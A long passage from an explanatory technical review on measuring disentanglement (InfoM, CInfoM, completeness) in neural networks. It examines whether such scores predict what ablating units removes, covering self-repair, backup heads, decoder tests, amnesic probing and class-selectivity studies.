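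Correlated factors cause a lot of apparent mixing in real data. *INTENSE* (2026), an analysis of recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, attributed about 40% of apparent mixed selectivity to correlations among the animals' behaviours. The rest remained after controlling for these correlations, so this step doesn't make every neuron appear to encode a single factor.

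Researchers disagree about how a score should treat mixed units when factors are correlated. Almudévar and Ortega want a mixed unit's score to rise as the factors become more similar, because the second factor then adds less new information. Joshi and colleagues want the score to stay the same if the network hasn't changed, which is more useful for planning an ablation. Ablating a unit that responds to both tense and genre will damage both, and the damage will show up on documents where the two don't agree, however rare those were in the test data. CInfoM meets Joshi and colleagues' requirement for pure units, which score 1 unless the correlation is perfect, but its value for mixed units can still change with the correlation, and neither team tested this.

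### Labels that conditioning cannot separate

CInfoM is undefined if the other labels completely determine a factor, because the conditional entropy in step 4 must be greater than zero. Researchers can easily create such a factor by accident. Shilov and colleagues assigned each Wikipedia article exactly one of 64 topics. If researchers treated these as 64 separate yes-or-no factors, any one of them would follow from the other 63, so they would have to use topic as a single factor with 64 values.

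Strong correlation makes the score sensitive to sampling error even when the correlation isn't perfect. If tense and genre agree 99% of the time, the conditional entropy is only 0.081 bits. If sampling error then makes unit 1 appear to give 0.01 bits of conditional information about genre, its score drops from 1 to 0.78. At 90% agreement, the same error lowers the score only to 0.96.

Some combinations of factors may also be absent from the data. If all the threat-related documents in a data set are academic papers, a unit that detects threats is active on exactly the same documents as a unit that detects threats only in academic prose. No formula can distinguish the two units without threat-related text in another style.

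Conditioning works only on factors that have labels. Missing labels can make a mixed unit look pure or a pure unit look mixed. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track its distance from three objects whose positions were correlated. Each unit coded for one object. But when they left one object out of the analysis, the units that coded for it seemed to respond to a mixture of the other two.

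Minimality offers a partial check for unlabelled factors. If a unit has a different level of activity for each of the four combinations of tense and legal language, and all four are equally likely, its activity has 2 bits of entropy. Tense explains only one of those bits, so minimality is 0.5 even if nobody has labelled legal language. The score shows that something besides tense affects the unit's activity, but doesn't identify it. Random noise would also lower minimality, so a low score is a reason to look for further labels, not proof that the unit mixes factors.

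### Estimating the score from data

Researchers must estimate all these quantities from a sample. Factors usually have a few distinct values, while a unit's activity can be any number. The simplest approach is to sort activity into bins and count, but the estimate then depends on how the bins are chosen. Both InfoM and CInfoM use a nearest-neighbour method instead. For each input, the method finds the inputs with the same factor value whose activity is closest, then counts how many inputs with other values lie within the same distance. If few do, the unit separates the values well and mutual information is high. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* uses the three nearest neighbours and reports that the results hardly depend on this number.

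CInfoM requires discrete factors because it treats each combination of factor values as one value of a larger factor. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, so a sample of 10,000 inputs would contain about ten of each on average, and correlation would leave some with none. CInfoM also subtracts one estimate from another, and their errors don't necessarily cancel. A short list of relevant factors is therefore better than a long one, but leaving out a correlated factor brings back the problem of the missing object.

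Dorrell and colleagues also define a linear version of CInfoM, for cases where the next step in the network can use only what a weighted sum can extract. Suppose a unit's activity is moderate for the present tense and, for the past tense, very high half the time and very low the other half. The tense can be determined exactly from this activity, but not by a linear model. The linear version replaces each entropy with the prediction error of the best linear or logistic regression, so it doesn't count this unit as carrying information about tense. The ordinary version is safer when later layers may be able to decode nonlinear signals, as they can in a language model.

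Silent units need a separate rule because their columns contain only zeros, which makes the ratio zero divided by zero. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* removes these units before averaging. For units with continuous activity, it removes any whose range is less than one twentieth of the largest range. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) keeps silent units when it computes Ridgeway and Mozer's score and gives each a 0. If half of a network's units are silent and the other half are perfectly modular, the first rule gives a score of 1 and the second gives 0.5. Dorrell and colleagues don't restate a rule in their definition of CInfoM, so anyone who reports the score should say which one they used. Removing units by range could also exclude a weakly active unit whose deletion would have a large effect because the weights that follow it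 are large.

Units that are active but carry no information about the labelled factors are a bigger problem. If a unit switches on and off at random, its mutual information with each of two independent yes-or-no factors, estimated by counting, will come out slightly above zero by chance. InfoM depends only on the ratio of these two estimates, so such a unit scores about 0.64 on average, and collecting more data doesn't help. CInfoM has the same weakness because it uses the same ratio. In a language model with 66,000 units and a handful of labels, most units might be like this, and their scores would dominate the average.

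Joshi and colleagues recommend computing every score a second time on random activity, with the same number of units, inputs and factors. The real network's score means little unless it is clearly higher than the random one. Chance correlations can also mislead the choice of units to ablate. By their approximation, the strongest chance correlation among *m* random units and a factor is about √(2 ln *m* / *n*) for *n* inputs. With 66,000 units and 500 inputs, that is 0.21, so the unit most correlated with a factor may be unrelated to it. With 10,000 inputs, it falls to 0.05.

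### What Dorrell and colleagues built the score to test

Whittington and colleagues had shown theoretically that certain networks become modular if the factors are statistically independent. Dorrell and colleagues argued that this condition is stricter than necessary, and that modularity depends mainly on whether the factors can reach their extreme values in every combination. To test this, they trained networks on correlated factors, so they needed a conditional score.

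In these networks, activity can't be negative, and training adds an energy penalty for high activity. Suppose two uncorrelated factors each range from −1 to 1. A unit that codes one of them needs a baseline of 1 to keep its activity from going below zero. Energy grows with the square of the baseline, so two units that each code one factor use 1² + 1² = 2. If both factors can be −1 at once, a single unit that adds them together needs a baseline of 2 and uses 4, so separate units use less energy. But suppose the data contain no inputs where both factors are very low, so that a plot of one factor against the other is a square with a corner missing. If the sum never falls below −1.3, the mixed unit needs a baseline of only 1.3. It uses 1.69, which is less than the two separate units use.

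The researchers proved an exact version of this condition for simple linear networks, where removing a single input could be enough to turn a modular solution into a mixed one. They then trained nonlinear networks on three tasks:

- reporting the location of a lit pixel, as in the toy task described earlier, with nine regions and nine positions in each
- compressing and reconstructing three numbers, each with 21 possible values
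- compressing and reconstructing 12,288 computer-generated images that varied in six factors.

In each task, they made the factors dependent in different ways. They cut off a corner of the joint range, added correlation while keeping all the corners, or removed inputs away from the corners. To compare these fairly, they measured the total dependence among the factors on a scale where 0 means independent. (Tense and genre in the earlier example would score 0.531.)

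In all three tasks, removing combinations of factor values from a corner lowered CInfoM much more than the other changes did at the same level of dependence. The pattern also appeared in networks that process sequences. In the pixel task, mixing occurred only when more than one combination was removed from the corner. Networks trained without the penalties on activity and weights formed mixed units even when the factors were independent.

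These experiments are good evidence that CInfoM can detect a change in how a network organises its units, because an unconditioned score would not have separated that change from the growing correlation. They don't show whether the score predicts the effects of ablation, since the researchers didn't ablate the units that scored well. The networks were also small, and their training pushed them towards modularity more directly than a language model's does. If the same principle holds in language models, a data set where all threat-related text is academic would be a bad starting point for deletion, because the lack of non-academic examples would encourage units that mix threat content with academic style.

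## Working out what ablation would leave behind

A developer can estimate what ablating units would achieve before doing it, by calculating how well an observer could still guess the factor from the activity of the remaining units. In the small networks below, ablation can remove less than half of the information about a factor, or none of it, even when the CInfoM score is perfect.

### What a correlated factor reveals

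In the earlier network, unit 1 codes only tense, unit 2 codes only genre, and CInfoM is 1.0. Ablating unit 1 leaves unit 2, which still provides 0.531 of the 1 bit of information about tense. Guessing "past" for fiction and "present" for non-fiction is right 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing with no information about the document.

The developer can't detect this with CInfoM, because Dorrell and colleagues designed it to discount exactly the information that survives ablation here. The overlap does lower the InfoM score, but the network of mixed units got the same low score, and ablation would cause a different problem there.

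### Copies

If we add unit 3, an exact copy of unit 1, CInfoM stays at 1.0 because all three units are still pure. Ablating unit 1 then removes nothing, since unit 3 still determines the tense.

The copy does lower completeness. If the predictor relies equally on units 1 and 3, completeness for tense is 1 − log₃ 2, or about 0.37. But the base of the logarithm is the number of units, so a copy lowers completeness less in a larger network. With two copies among 66,000 units, completeness is 0.94, close to the maximum of 1.

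The table behind the score shows units 1 and 3 as equally informative about tense, so a developer who uses it will ablate both. Removing a capability may require ablating many more units, though. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, trained small networks to classify images and ablated neurons in order of how informative they were. In one layer of 500 neurons, 100 of the most informative were enough for full accuracy, but the researchers had to ablate about 250 before the network could no longer classify anything.

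### Information split between units

Copies are easy to find because each one is informative by itself. Suppose instead that the original two-unit network gains a unit 3 that switches on and off at random, and a unit 4 that does the same as unit 3 for present-tense documents and the opposite for past-tense documents. Unit 4 is on half the time in either tense, so neither new unit carries any information about tense by itself. Together they determine it, because they match when the document is in the present tense and differ when it is in the past tense. Logicians call this relation *exclusive or* (XOR). Amjad and colleagues use the same construction to show how neurons can be uninformative individually but decisive together.

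Ablating unit 1 leaves all the information about tense in place. The table doesn't show this, because units 3 and 4 have zeros in every column. If a developer excludes these units as uninformative, CInfoM stays at 1.0. If the developer keeps them, sampling error gives them arbitrary scores, like those of any active unit unrelated to the labels. Completeness doesn't reveal the remaining information either, since a decision tree can predict tense from unit 1 alone and will give the other units no importance.

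The conditional score can detect the problem if the random signal has a label. For example, unit 3 might record whether the document has an even number of words, and the developer might have labelled that. Unit 4 then counts as an equal mixture of tense and word-count parity, and the network's CInfoM falls from 1.0 to 0.81, but InfoM would still miss the problem.

An exact XOR is probably rare in trained networks, but weaker forms of joint coding seem to be common. In the first layer of one of their networks, Amjad and colleagues found neurons whose activity varied a lot but which each carried little information about the image's class. Ablating them in order of informativeness had nearly the same effect as ablating them at random. The researchers believe these neurons identify the class jointly.

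### A low score and a clean deletion

The score can also be too low. Suppose tense is +1 for past and −1 for present, genre is +1 for fiction and −1 for non-fiction, and the two are independent. Unit A's activity is tense plus genre, and unit B's is tense minus genre. Each unit depends equally on both factors, so CInfoM is 0.

Ablating unit A is a poor way to remove tense, because unit B alone still allows a correct guess 75% of the time and the network loses just as much information about genre. But the average of the two units is exactly the tense. If the developer subtracts it from both, unit A holds the genre and unit B holds its negative, so tense is gone and genre is intact. This subtraction deletes one *direction* in the space of possible activity patterns, just as ablating a unit deletes the direction along that unit's axis.

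The table shows what each deletion leaves. The fourth column subtracts what the genre label alone would reveal about tense.

| Network and deletion | CInfoM | Bits about tense left | Bits that genre doesn't explain | Best guess at tense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two pure units, correlated factors; ablate unit 1 | 1.0 | 0.531 | 0 | 90% |
| The same with a copy of unit 1; ablate unit 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.469 | 100% |
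| The same with an XOR pair instead; ablate unit 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.469 | 100% |
| Sum and difference units; ablate unit A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Sum and difference units; delete the shared direction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

So a low CInfoM means that the developer shouldn't delete whole units. It doesn't mean that the network can't lose the factor cleanly.

### Inferred and stored information

The 90% accuracy in the top row comes from genre, not from a failure of deletion. Any network that can tell fiction from non-fiction makes the same guess about tense possible, even if it never learned about tense. The copy and the XOR pair, however, preserve information about tense that genre doesn't supply.

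Average accuracy doesn't separate these cases well, because guessing from genre scores 90% and using a second copy of tense scores 100%. The difference comes entirely from the 10% of documents where tense and genre don't match, which guessing from genre always gets wrong. A developer should therefore test on data with equal numbers of all four combinations of tense and genre. Guessing from genre is then right only 50% of the time, while using a second copy of tense is still right 100% of the time.

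The same reasoning applies to dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model still scored above chance on their biology test, so an ablated model that scores equally well may be relying only on what it can work out from general biology. If even that is too dangerous, the developer also has to remove some of the general biology and accept the damage.

This comparison depends on good labels for what the network is supposed to keep. If nobody has labelled genre, the information about tense in unit 2 looks like a second copy, even though it isn't stored separately from genre. The developer might then ablate unit 2 to remove that copy, which would destroy the network's ability to recognise fiction.

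### Layers that compensate

The calculations so far treat the remaining activity as fixed. In a network with many layers, ablating a unit changes the input to all later layers, whose activity can change in ways that partly make up for the loss.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a language model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer adds its output to a running total, which the model finally converts into a *logit*, or score, for every possible next token. Researchers can therefore calculate how much one layer adds directly to the logit of the model's preferred answer. One would expect removing the layer's normal output to lower the logit by at least this much, because later layers also lose an input they may rely on.

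It usually fell by less. The researchers gave the model 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as asking which sport a named person plays, and replaced one layer's output at a time with its output for a different prompt. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late layers of neurons that normally lower the preferred answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle of the model, where these changes were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost logit. This happened even though the model's training didn't switch units off at random, which had been an earlier explanation for how models learn to cope with missing parts.

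Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect, known as *self-repair*, when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary training text. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next. On some tokens, the model did better without the head.

Some of this repair doesn't involve a second copy of anything. One cause is normalisation, which divides the running total by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Another cause is that later neurons often cancel part of what a head adds. If a head adds 1 to a logit and later neurons subtract 0.7 in response, ablating the head also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, which was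 the head's net contribution.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of cancellation is the general explanation. They studied four language models that judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons gradually, from its normal value (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1), and measured how much each of 81 later directions supported the correct verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

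contribution = own + γλ

Here *own* is what the direction contributes when the main neurons carry no signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to them. These directions didn't stay flat and then jump, as a component would if it became active only when the main neurons failed. In 52 of the 68, γ was negative, so they already counteracted the main neurons in the intact model, and ablation only removed that effect. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments, which used different interventions and measures.

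Ahmad and colleagues also show why setting a neuron to zero can be misleading. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 3 for true statements and 5 for false ones. Its neutral value is 4, so setting it to zero sends later layers the signal for a true statement at four times the usual strength.

Other evidence suggests that some components do hold a working second copy. In one well-studied example, GPT-2 Small, a small language model, completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads do most of the copying of "Mary" to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), ablating all three reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 logits out of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of ablating each head alone. Rushing and Nanda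 report that these backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text even when nothing is ablated, which suggests that they have the ability themselves.

The two accounts conflict on this example. Ahmad and colleagues could apply their method to ten of the heads. Seven followed the straight-line rule, and all seven opposed the main heads before any ablation. Gong and colleagues showed that ablating the main heads while freezing the backups at their pre-ablation output sharply reduces the name's lead. But freezing would also stop an opposing head from reducing its opposition, so the result doesn't settle which account is right. The difference matters for deletion because a true backup is a copy that the developer has missed, whereas a head that merely stops opposing "Mary" may not be able to find the name.

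A score computed on the intact network may be unable to find such a backup. Gong and colleagues proved that a fully dormant backup can have the same activity as an irrelevant unit, and that ablating either one alone can have no effect. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads working and once with them switched off, and look for candidates whose ablation has a larger effect the second time. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead switched off three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the method no longer found the backups, so it responds to which heads are missing and not just to the amount of damage.

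Compensation may be weaker in larger models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used the same name-copying task to compare six models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ablated enough heads in each to remove 0.5 logits of direct support for the right name. The smallest model recovered all of it and ended slightly above its starting level, while the largest still showed a loss of about 0.38. This seems to be mainly because small models suppress the right name more before ablation, by 1.1 logits compared with 0.2, and so have more suppression to release. The same deletion could therefore look less effective in a small model than in a large one, but this is a single task, and other capabilities may have more backups.

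*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports similar compensation in an image model, so the effect isn't limited to text. There, too, the compensation depended on what the ablated part had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

### Testing all the remaining units together

Training a *decoder* is a better test of what ablation would leave behind than any score of single units. A decoder is a separate model that tries to predict the target factor from all the remaining units at once, so it can use copies, correlated factors and joint codes even if the developer doesn't know which are present.

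*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* proposes a version called *neuron knockout*, after the technique of disabling a gene to learn what it does. The researchers assigned a different unit to each factor. For each factor, they trained one small neural network to predict it from all units and another to predict it from all units except the assigned one. If the assigned unit holds all the information about the factor, the second network should fail.

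The decoder without the assigned unit often did nearly as well as the decoder with access to all units. The researchers tested several methods meant to produce disentangled representations of images. When they used β-VAE, a standard method, on pictures of coloured 3D shapes, the decoder with all units was 99.8% accurate on average, and leaving out the assigned unit lowered accuracy by only 8.0 percentage points. With another method, the drop was 2.5 points. The best result on these pictures was a drop of 60.2 points from an accuracy of 96.2%. Correlated factors can't explain the surviving information, because this data set contains every combination of factor values equally often. But leaving out a single unit doesn't show whether that information comes from plain copies or from joint codes. A developer planning a deletion would also leave out every unit on the list, rather than just one.

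The decoder has to be able to read complicated codes, or it can miss much of the information. On dSprites, another of the data sets, a decoder limited to weighted sums of the β-VAE's units was 46.2% accurate, while the small neural network was 89.4% accurate.

To apply the test to a planned deletion in a language model, the developer could proceed as follows:

1. Switch off the chosen units and record the activity of the others while the model runs in that state. Activity from the intact model would include signals that later layers had received from the chosen units, and would leave out backups that only become active after the ablation.
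2. Train a decoder on some of the documents and measure its accuracy on others, with the factors balanced so that correlations don't help.
3. Train a second decoder that sees only the labels of the factors the model should keep. Any advantage of the first decoder over this one is a sign of stored information.
4. Repeat the test with randomly assigned target labels, to see how much the decoder can achieve by memorising.

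The choice of layer also matters. A document's words show its tense, so a powerful decoder that reads units close to the input will find the tense whatever the developer has ablated. For a factor like this, the test makes sense only at or after the layer where units are ablated, and even there the model may work out the tense again from the words. Factual knowledge is different, because a question about a virus doesn't contain its answer. If a decoder can predict answers about facts that were not in its own training data, the information probably comes from the model's weights.

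If a powerful decoder with plenty of data fails, that is good evidence that little information remains. Success is harder to interpret, because a decoder can find information that the network never uses.

### Information that the network doesn't use

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) devised a way to check whether a network uses the information a decoder can find in it. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property of each word from the last layer of the language model BERT, deleted the directions the classifier relied on, and trained another. They repeated this until no linear classifier could do better than always choosing the most common answer. Then they measured whether BERT had become worse at predicting words. Because the method deletes directions rather than units, it also works when every unit mixes several properties.

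The classifier could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet deleting this information didn't reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. The classifier was only slightly better at identifying a word's detailed part of speech, at 90%, but deleting that information reduced BERT's accuracy to 12%. Across the six properties tested, how easily a classifier could read a property was almost unrelated to how much BERT depended on it.

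The size of the drop for parts of speech is less reliable, because the method had to delete 585 directions, and deleting the same number at random also lowered accuracy, to 56%. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion, so the original method couldn't show that BERT used the information. They then tried a more precise method, which compares the average activity for each part of speech with the average for all the others and deletes only the directions in which these differ. Deleting those 45 directions lowered accuracy to 65%, while deleting 45 random directions left it at 94%. So BERT does use parts of speech, but less than the original experiment suggested. The result for phrase boundaries is less open to this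 objection, because the method deleted only 36 directions and accuracy didn't fall.

These methods remove only information that a weighted sum can extract. In the XOR example, units 3 and 4 have the same average activity for both tenses, so the methods would have no difference between averages to delete and would leave the pair unchanged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists effective erasure as one of the assumptions of amnesic probing. If the erasure is incomplete, a model whose behavior doesn't change may still be using the remaining information.

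Whether a network uses some information can also depend on the task. In the experiment above, BERT could see the words it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, deleting the information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, slightly more than deleting random directions did. They suggest that BERT mostly uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers, and that the last layer still contains this information but doesn't use it. The leftover information still matters if the developer publishes the weights, because someone could fine-tune the later layers to use it.

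## Ablating the units and measuring what is lost

A network may not use all the information that a decoder can find in it, so the developer also has to switch the units off and test the model. If a disentanglement score is a good guide, switching off the units it marks as specific to the target capability should damage that capability more, and everything else less, than switching off other units.

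### The procedure

The developer can run the test in four steps:

1. Rank the units within each layer by how specifically they carry the target factor, and set aside some data for testing.
2. Ablate the top unit, then measure loss or accuracy on the target capability and on each of the other capabilities separately.
3. Ablate the next unit as well, measure again, and continue. The result is one curve per capability, showing performance against the number of ablated units.
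4. Repeat the test with random sets of the same size from the same layers.

Setting units to zero and setting them to their average activation can give different results. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the two in image classifiers and found that the average did significantly more damage, possibly because many units in such networks are off for most images, so later layers more often receive zero from them. In a few of Amjad and colleagues' networks, however, the average did slightly less damage. A conclusion that holds for only one version is therefore suspect, and it's worth running both.

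A developer who plans to publish a model's weights also has to build the ablation into them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) did this in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* by setting a unit's incoming weights and its bias (a constant added to its input) to zero. With those weights still at zero, a bias that makes the unit always output its average would give mean ablation instead.

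The set of ablated units has to grow because ablating one unit often has no effect when others carry the same information. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks with dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the units at each training step. These networks lost very little accuracy until they had ablated about the same fraction of units. Anyone who stopped ablating before that point would have concluded that the units hardly mattered.

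Ablating random sets of units shows how much damage comes from losing any units at all, and that damage varies between networks. When Morcos and colleagues ablated units in random order, networks that had memorised wrongly labelled images lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on correct labels. The developer therefore needs several random sets from the same network (Morcos and colleagues used 10 random orders). A stricter control would also choose random units whose weights are similar in size to those of the units being tested. Barrett and colleagues report that the summed absolute value of a unit's weights is one of the best predictors of its importance, so ablating units with large weights might do more damage than ablating a random set, whatever information the units carry.

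### Class selectivity and overall accuracy

Researchers first ran experiments like this on image classifiers. They mostly measured *class selectivity*, which is how strongly a unit prefers one class of image. Morcos and colleagues defined it as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activity over all other classes. A unit that is active only for dogs scores 1, and a unit that is equally active for every class scores 0.

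Class selectivity is only a rough stand-in for a disentanglement score. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, has six classes of animals and four of vehicles. A unit that is on for every animal and off for every vehicle tracks a single property, but its selectivity is only 0.29. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using mutual information between a unit's activity and the class, and got similar results.

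One study ablated units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with the resulting increase in the network's overall loss. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted the increase in loss. In a CIFAR-10 network, it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to increase the loss less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. A larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, also showed no sign that selective units mattered more.

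If these results carried over to capabilities in language models, a developer who ablated the units that look most specific would do no better than one who chose units at random. But overall loss is the wrong measure for a developer who wants to damage one capability without changing average performance.

### Damage to one class

Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment but measured accuracy on each class separately. One of their networks, AlexNet, sorts photographs into 365 kinds of places. Ablating a unit that responds to beds lowered the network's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Ablating a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units lowered accuracy on some class by at least 10 points when ablated,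 although no single unit lowered overall accuracy by more than 1 point.

Overall accuracy hides such damage because it averages over many classes. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 50 points on one of them lowers overall accuracy by 50/365, or about 0.14 points. Some classes also improve slightly after an ablation, and these gains offset some of the loss.

When a unit is ablated, the worst-affected of the 365 classes will usually show a loss even if the unit does nothing special, so Zhou and colleagues needed a control. They mixed the units of a layer with a random rotation, deleted one direction of the rotated activity, and rotated back. Deleting a random direction did less damage to the worst-affected class than ablating a real unit did, so individual units do specialise.

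On this measure, ablating a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy for its worst-affected class. Zhou and colleagues consider this relationship particularly strong. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original experiment, call it relatively weak. They give the correlation as about −0.22 (negative because they count a drop in accuracy as a negative number), which accounts for only about 5% of the variation between units. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

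Selectivity is more useful for predicting *which* class an ablation will damage most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the units of three networks to predict this class from a unit's selectivity for every class. It was right for 38% of the units in two other networks, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. Selectivity therefore contains information about a unit's role, but a developer relying on these predictions would still be wrong about most units.

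Zhou and colleagues also ablated growing sets of units, at each step removing whichever unit lowered accuracy on a chosen class the most. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random sets of the same size had a negligible effect. A small set of units can therefore matter a great deal to one class. But this doesn't show that choosing units by selectivity would produce the same set, because the researchers chose units by their effect on accuracy. A developer could do the same without computing a score, although trying every unit at every step would be slow in a model with 66,000 of them.

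### Comparing units within a layer

The choice of outcome can't explain all of the original result. In a network with ten classes, losing one class completely would lower overall accuracy by up to 10 points, which is easy to detect. Yet Morcos and colleagues found no useful relationship in their ten-class networks either.

Amjad and colleagues suggest that comparing units from different layers was part of the problem. They trained simple networks on three datasets of small images and ablated growing sets of neurons, starting with the least informative ones. When they ranked neurons across the whole network, removing the least informative did more damage than removing neurons at random. When they ranked each layer separately, removing the least informative neurons usually did less damage than random removal, and removing the most informative ones did more.

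A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose two neurons in the first layer carry 0.1 and 0.2 bits about the class, and ablating them lowers accuracy by 4 and 5 points, respectively. Two neurons in the second layer carry 0.5 and 0.6 bits, and ablating them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, the more informative neuron matters more. Across the whole network, the more informative neurons seem to matter less, because they are all in the second layer. This is called Simpson's paradox. In the real networks, the second layer depended entirely on first-layer neurons that were individually uninformative. The second-layer neurons were informative, but each had many substitutes.

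This explanation is also incomplete, since Morcos and colleagues had checked individual layers of their larger networks and still found no positive relationship. One difference is that they ablated single units, whereas Amjad and colleagues ablated sets, so copies of a unit were less likely to mask the effect of removing it. Another is that the larger networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity during training. Amjad and colleagues found a weak relationship in networks with batch normalisation and in those with a different activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output).

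The effect of ablation also depends on the layer. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) ablated growing sets of units in ResNet-50, an ImageNet network with four successive groups of layers. Removing the most selective units first reduced overall accuracy less than removing random ones in the first three groups, but more in the last group. They argue that many selective units in the earlier layers are left over from the start of training, when such units served as crude shortcuts to the answer. Preventing selective units from forming at the start of training harmed the finished network, but suppressing them from the fifth pass through the data onwards made little difference.

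A highly specific unit in an early layer may contribute little to the finished network. A developer should compare each set of deleted units with random units from the same layer. A score averaged over all layers would hide differences between layers.

### Training selectivity up or down

Ablation shows how much a finished network depends on its selective units, but the network might have managed equally well with a different arrangement. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the training objective:

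loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity to 40% of its normal level did not affect accuracy, and reducing it to about 5% lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. In a network trained on a harder image dataset, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2 points. Increasing selectivity significantly reduced accuracy in every network tested.

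Leavitt and Morcos checked whether selectivity had moved from single units to combinations of units. They searched for the most selective weighted combinations and found that these had become less selective too. So a network can recognise a class without any unit or weighted combination of units that responds mainly to that class.

A developer who finds no units specific to a capability therefore can't conclude that the capability is absent. It may be spread over units that all do other things too, in which case ablating whole units would be the wrong tool. But the experiment doesn't show that selective units are useless where they exist, because a network trained without them had the chance to learn another solution, unlike one that loses them after training.

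A second paper by Leavitt and Morcos, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), criticises the habit of assuming that a neuron with a recognisable preference is responsible for a definite part of the task. They want researchers to state that assumption as a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. For an ablation, a suitable hypothesis would be that removing the chosen units lowers performance on the target capability more than removing any of, say, 20 random sets of units from the same layers, and lowers no other capability by more than a stated amount.

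### The closest test in a language model

Early results for text were as mixed as those for images. Leavitt and Morcos mention two from 2019. Dalvi and colleagues found that ablating neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones. Donnelly and Roegiest ablated a well-known neuron that responds to the sentiment of a review, with unclear effects on performance.

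Mueller and colleagues come closest to testing whether a disentanglement score predicts the effects of changing a unit in a modern language model. They scored units using labelled factors, then intervened on the same units. They used 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from their grammar, such as "The expert announces the parameters in recent days." The sentences are labelled for voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other).

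The models were Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, which have about 70 million and 2 billion parameters. The units were features from several kinds of sparse autoencoder. Mueller and colleagues trained most of these autoencoders on the generated sentences, and could make two concept values occur together more often in this training data, for example by adding positive sentences about science.

On a later version of Eastwood and Williams's scores, every type of autoencoder had high disentanglement and low completeness. Most features were informative about one concept, but it generally took about ten features to predict a concept nearly as well as possible. The models' own neurons had lower disentanglement. Joshi and colleagues found that having many more units than factors inflates this score, so some of the difference may be an artefact.

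On this evidence, one would expect a change to a single feature to affect one concept, perhaps weakly, and leave the others alone. Mueller and colleagues tested this by *steering*, which means setting a feature to a chosen value while the model runs. For each concept value, such as past tense, they took the feature that correlated with it most strongly and set it to five times its highest activity in the training data. A classifier on the model's last layer then measured how far the log-odds of every concept value had moved. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that something is the case divided by the probability that it isn't.)

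They summarised the results in two ratios. Let Δ(*i*, *j*) be the size of the change in concept value *j* when one steers the top feature for concept value *i*. Then

steering selectivity of feature *i* = Δ(*i*, *i*) / Σ Δ(*i*, *j*)

independence of concept value *i* = Δ(*i*, *i*) / Σ Δ(*j*, *i*)

Both sums run over the values *j* of the other concepts, so the sums for past tense leave out present tense. Steering selectivity compares a feature's intended effect with all its side effects. Independence compares the effect of a concept's own feature with the effects of all the other features on that concept.

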